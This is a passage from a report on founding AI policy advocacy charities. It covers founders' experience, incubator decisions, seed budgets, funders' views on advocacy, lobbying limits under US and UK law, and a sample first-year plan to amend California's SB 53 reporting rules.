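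| Center for AI Policy (CAIP) | Technical AI safety research (Larsen) | Politics and legal drafting; the first bill took ten months |
| Encode | High school (Revanur) | Law, so Encode hired lawyers |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Congress and the Defense Department (Carson); a health start-up (Gastfriend) | No obvious gap |

Inexperience did the least damage where founders could hire someone to fill the gap or where the work was repetitive. ControlAI reports in its fundraising case, *USD50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (2026), that its work with lawmakers began with staff who had no insider networks and at most a few years in policy. Its managers set numerical targets, such as signatures, which they think even a new graduate can work towards. They revise the briefing every week based on lawmakers' responses, so each new employee starts with a better version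 than the last one had.

ControlAI's record supports this for collecting signatures, but it is weaker evidence about who should write a bill. Miotti was also not a complete newcomer. He had spent about nine months as a technology policy consultant in Brussels and then led strategy and governance at the AI company Conjecture, according to The Org's *Andrea Miotti*.

Inexperience hurt most when founders had to work out what to ask for, as CEAP's founders did. In AI policy, founders also need both political and technical expertise. CAIP started without political experience and, according to a former employee, had too little technical knowledge.

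No two of these campaigns differ only in their founders' experience, so comparing them can't show how much that experience matters. Encode helped pass a law and CAIP didn't, but Encode was five years old by then and was lobbying a legislature that wanted to act.

### The track for specialists

AIM has decided that some ideas suit specialist founders better than generalists. In *Introducing the Specialist Founder Track of Charity* (2026), it invited mid-career professionals to apply to start one of two charities. One would make a new attempt at CEAP's work on foreign aid, and the other would press governments and food companies to reduce the salt in processed food.

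AIM estimated that the salt campaign could avert a DALY for $1 in Indonesia, one of the lowest costs it had ever estimated. Yet it had offered the idea in five consecutive rounds without finding the right founders. Staff concluded that the founder was unlikely to be someone who "discovers salt policy during the program".

The aid charity's closure is some evidence that generalists struggle with that kind of work. The salt idea is much weaker evidence, because no generalist has tried it and failed. It resembles LEEP's campaign in that manufacturers would have to change their recipes and a laboratory could measure the result. But people can taste salt, and the food companies are probably larger and better organised than Malawi's paint manufacturers were.

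For the salt charity, AIM wanted someone who had worked in or alongside a health ministry, food regulator or public health authority and already knew officials or people in the industry. It also wanted applicants to accept that progress would take years. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Specialist Founder Track* explains that the incubator kept both ideas out of its regular round because they depend so heavily on a founder's experience, credibility and networks. The incubator planned to pair the specialist with a generalist but was open to a solo founder or two specialists. The programme was due to run in September and October 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

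ARI, a Washington advocacy group, already has such a pair of co-founders. ARI's *Team* lists them as Brad Carson, a former congressman and acting under secretary of defense, and Eric Gastfriend, who ran a digital health company. The best specialist for an AI charity is probably someone who has worked in the legislature or agency it wants to persuade, because technical advice is easier to get from outside than a reputation among legislators.

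### People who moved into AI

The clearest link between incubated policy charities and AI governance is Mathias Bonde, a co-founder of CEAP who is listed as head of advocacy on ControlAI's *About Us* page. ControlAI focuses on one subject and makes the same short request to every lawmaker, which is consistent with the lessons of his CEAP post-mortem. But Bonde does not seem to have written publicly about what he reused, and his job title does not show how much of the method is his.

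The tobacco campaigners Caleb Parikh and Joel Burke had hoped to use what they learned about policy on AI safety. Parikh later led EA Funds, whose grant-making funds include one for AI safety and other long-term risks, so he applied his experience to funding organisations instead of lobbying. A Joel Burke served as an AI fellow for Senator Mike Rounds, according to a biography from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). *Joel Burke*, published by the foreign policy institute FPRI, adds that he advised members of Congress on technology and AI. The FAS biography's career history omits the tobacco charities, so this may be another person with the same name. Neither Parikh nor Burke appears to have published an account of which methods carried over from tobacco policy to AI safety.

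Training for Good is the nearest thing to an incubated AI governance charity. According to a reader's comment on *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator instead*, it started without a focus on AI, health or animals and came to run two AI-related fellowships. Its history shows that an incubated charity can move into AI, but fellowships prepare people for jobs, so they can't show whether a pair of incubated founders could get an AI law passed.

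### Why the incubator has stayed out of AI

In October 2023, Joey Savoie, who then ran the incubator, wrote in a discussion titled *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* (2023) that donors had offered funding for AI many times. He did not expect the incubator to work on AI, however much money was available. None of the staff considered it their top cause, for varied reasons that were mostly "something close to epistemic scepticism".

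Savoie did not elaborate, but he presumably meant that it is doubtful anyone can know enough about AI's dangers to tell which projects reduce them. That would be a serious problem for an incubator that chooses ideas by comparing their estimated cost-effectiveness. An estimate for an AI law depends so heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe that it would be hard to rank the law against a campaign on salt.

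When AIM opened an accelerator for for-profit companies, one critic complained that it should have helped AI safety first, because the field had too few organisations to employ many of its talented people. Others replied that AIM's staff ranked other causes higher, and that new AI safety groups could already raise money more easily than new health or animal charities. The research organisation Redwood, for example, had received over $20 million in about two years. One reader thought the field lacked people who could manage researchers, rather than organisations, and that any new organisation would have to compete for them.

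AIM has since changed its chief executive, but its position appears to be the same. In her July 2026 interview with Coefficient Giving, Samantha Kagel named health systems, economic growth, mental health and family planning as areas to explore, and did not mention AI. The round that starts in February 2027 is only for animal charities. Its founders will receive a broad problem instead of a finished idea, and three months of funding to look for a solution before pitching to donors. That format might suit AI governance, where one vote in Congress can make a good request useless. CEAP's founders also had to search for a request, but they were already running a charity at the time.

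Kagel also said that an established organisation can be better placed to run a project that depends on influencing people who are hard to reach. Many AI policy campaigns fit that description. Before setting up a new organisation, a would-be founder should therefore ask whether Encode or a similar group would run the campaign.

People who still want to start their own group have other sources of support. Atlas Computing works most like AIM: it finds problems that no one has taken responsibility for, drafts milestones, looks for early funders and recruits an expert to take over. The directory *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship* also lists the Generator Residency, run by Kairos and Constellation, which mainly incubates projects. An earlier version, *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, includes Halcyon Futures, which helps start new projects and makes grants and investments. Another directory, *Founder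 Toolkit*, lists Seldon Lab's 12-week programme for companies and project ideas from Julian Hazell, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. Much of this support is for companies and technical projects, so a founder should ask early whether a programme will pay for lobbying.

### What a seed grant buys

Incubated policy charities started with $20,000 to about $170,000. *Charity Founder*, an Ambitious Impact advertisement from early 2026, lists founders' pay as $50,000 to $70,000 a year. At $60,000 each, two founders' salaries would use up $20,000 in two months. A $160,000 grant would cover both salaries for a year and leave $40,000 for everything else.

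Judging by CAIP's final budget, the same $160,000 would pay for one employee in Washington, including offices, events and other costs. LEEP, whose staff work in many countries, had staff costs of about $85,000 per employee in 2025, assuming its headcount rose evenly over the year. Costs in London and Brussels probably fall between the two. Belgian employers also pay social security contributions of roughly a quarter of each salary, which are easy to leave out of a first budget.

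Founders then face a gap between seed money and the first large grant. LEEP noticed this within eight months of starting. Some funders required a charity to have been registered for a certain time, often three years, or to have a fairly large budget already. Even interested funders took a long time to decide. LEEP was still about $200,000 short for its second year, although a regulator had already agreed to act. An AI charity without an early result like that will have more trouble getting through this gap, and should start asking for its second grant while it still has at least six months of money.

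In its account of the Policy Entrepreneurship Network, Charity Entrepreneurship lists good connections to donors among the lessons. The incubator provides introductions as well as training, which is a less flattering explanation for why some incubated charities survive.

Relying on a few donors is dangerous even for a larger group, as CAIP found when most of its funders withdrew at about the same time. Large donors are hard to replace with small ones. ControlAI estimated that $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence. One reader urged it to recruit hundreds of thousands of people giving $10 to $20 a month, but at the time it was not set up to take small donations. At $15 a month each, it would need nearly 280,000 donors to raise $50 million a year.

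Readers also objected to the 10%, which two authors had each based largely on gut feeling, and ControlAI changed the article's title in response. One reader said that annual reports with accurate past forecasts of costs and results would have made the estimate more believable. A new charity can start such a record in its first month by writing down what it expects each quarter to cost and achieve.

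### What funders think of advocacy

Large AI safety funders publish little about why they accept or reject advocacy groups, so their past grants are often the best guide to what they will fund. By September 2025, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had publicly recommended one large grant for this kind of lobbying, to ARI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP, Encode and others. The Future of Life Institute, which has its own lobbying arm, had funded Encode. Founders Pledge did not fund 501(c)(4) organisations, which American law allows to lobby without limit, and the Long-Term Future Fund had no public grants to them.

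The former CAIP staff member who compiled this list estimated that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million a year. The true share could be from 1% to 15%, because donors often keep political grants private. If $20 million is about right, ControlAI's proposed budget would be two and a half times what all direct advocacy received in a year.

The same person found that funders mainly worried that a weak group would use up policymakers' limited time, and that advocacy could do lasting damage by making AI safety a partisan issue or locking in a bad law. The first worry is less convincing when a meeting makes an official more interested. The second is a good reason to look closely at a group's leaders, and may explain why ARI, led by a former congressman, won a grant that CAIP did not. A new pair of generalists could address this second worry by showing a funder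 the exact text they will ask for and naming the experienced person who checks it.

### Choosing a legal form

Most American charities have 501(c)(3) status. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, but lobbying can't be a substantial part of their work. Because "substantial" is vague, a charity can choose a fixed limit instead by making the 501(h) election. Its lobbying limit is then 20% of the first $500,000 it spends each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. At most a quarter of that limit can go toward urging the public to contact legislators.

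A charity with a $225,000 budget could therefore spend $45,000 on lobbying, and one with CAIP's $1.6 million could spend $230,000. These limits cover attempts to influence legislation. Asking an agency to enforce an existing rule generally doesn't count, nor does publishing balanced research. A campaign like LEEP's first one would fit comfortably within the limits, but a group that exists to pass a bill could exceed them within months.

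A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit for its purpose, but its donors generally get no tax deduction, and many foundations and donor-advised funds won't give to one. Some groups run both a charity for research and a 501(c)(4) for lobbying, but keeping two sets of accounts is a lot of work for two people. A new group can also use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives donations on its behalf. Charity Entrepreneurship supports its charities through one in Maryland. All of a sponsor's projects share its lobbying limit, so founders should ask how much of it they may use.

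In England and Wales, a charity may campaign for a change in the law if this furthers its charitable purpose. Changing the law can't be its purpose, and it can't support a political party. A charity that protects people from dangerous technology could press for a licensing law, but an organisation set up solely to get superintelligence banned would probably not qualify as a charity. A non-profit company without charitable status has more freedom to campaign, but donations to it don't qualify for Gift Aid tax relief. ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States.

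Working in another country can bring further duties. ControlAI has been in the German parliament's lobby register since January (Bundestag, 2026), and had to disclose its funding sources and its 2025 lobbying costs and staff, both zero. Founders should ask a lawyer about such registers before their first meeting with a legislator, because registration thresholds vary by jurisdiction.

### A first year for two people

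Suppose two founders, one of whom has worked in California's legislature, start on 1 January 2027. They ask the legislature to restore one phrase that was removed from SB 53 in September 2025, so that developers must report a loss of control that damages property even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face made the problem clear, the wording already exists, and OpenAI has called for a stronger law. The change is therefore easier to win, but others may win it without the founders, so they first need to find out who else is working on it.

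The founders' equivalent of a paint study is a test of the wording. Two lawyers separately decide whether a company would have to report each of the 27 incidents that OpenAI has publicly disclosed, under both the current text and the old text. They then compare answers, and the founders publish every disagreement. The study can't cover incidents that OpenAI kept private, and some public descriptions may be too thin to classify, but it should show legislators which reports they gave up by changing the text.

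| Expense | Cost |
|---|---|
| Two founders at $70,000 | $140,000 |
| Payroll taxes and health insurance | $28,000 |
| Lawyers for the study and the bill's text | $20,000 |
| Registration, accounting and insurance | $12,000 |
| Travel to Sacramento | $15,000 |
| Reserve for closing down | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$225,000** |

If the founders' time were their only lobbying expense, the limit for a 501(c)(3) would let them spend only about a quarter of that time on the bill. They therefore set up a 501(c)(4), after checking that their donors will accept this. They raise $145,000 at the start, the average for AIM's 2024–25 charities, and donors promise to give the other $80,000 if the campaign passes a test on 30 June.

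The dates below follow the legislature's usual calendar.

| Date in 2027 | Milestone | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | SB 53's sponsors and ten legislative offices confirm that nobody is already drafting the change | Offer the study to whoever is, and choose another ask |
| 15 February | The study shows that the old wording would cover at least five more incidents | Publish it and drop the ask |
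| Late February | A legislator introduces the change or a placeholder bill | Look for another AI bill to amend |
| 30 June | The phrase is in the published text of a bill | Stop, and return what is left |
| Mid-September | Both houses pass the bill | Continue only if its author will try again in 2028 and a new funder joins |
| Mid-October | The governor signs it | Apply the same two conditions |

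The founders also stop if Congress bars states from making such rules, unless a federal legislator wants to use the phrase. If the bill becomes law, they spend the last weeks of the year asking the state's emergency office how it will handle the new reports, and decide with their donors whether that work needs a separate organisation.

Ending the campaign if it hasn't passed a law within a year would be too strict, because most lobbying takes longer. The June test is whether the campaign's text is in a bill by then, which is unlikely unless somebody in the legislature wants the change. As an invented example, suppose a third of campaigns like this would eventually win, and that 80% of those would have their text in a bill by June, compared with 20% of the rest. A campaign that passes the test then has a 67% chance of winning, and one that fails has an 11% chance. Counting friendly meetings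 would be a much weaker test, because winning and losing campaigns would both have plenty of them.

The rule will sometimes end a campaign that needed only a few more months. Its advantage is that the founders agree to it before they have spent a year hoping for the bill to pass. Eustis-Guthrie and Williamson, in *Why We Shut Down*, argue that people running aid projects need both the tools to recognise projects that don't work and an incentive to end them. Here the incentive is the $80,000, which arrives only if the campaign passes the test. If the campaign fails, and the founders have spent at an even rate, they will have used about $112,500, leaving around $32,500 for final bills and refunds to donors.
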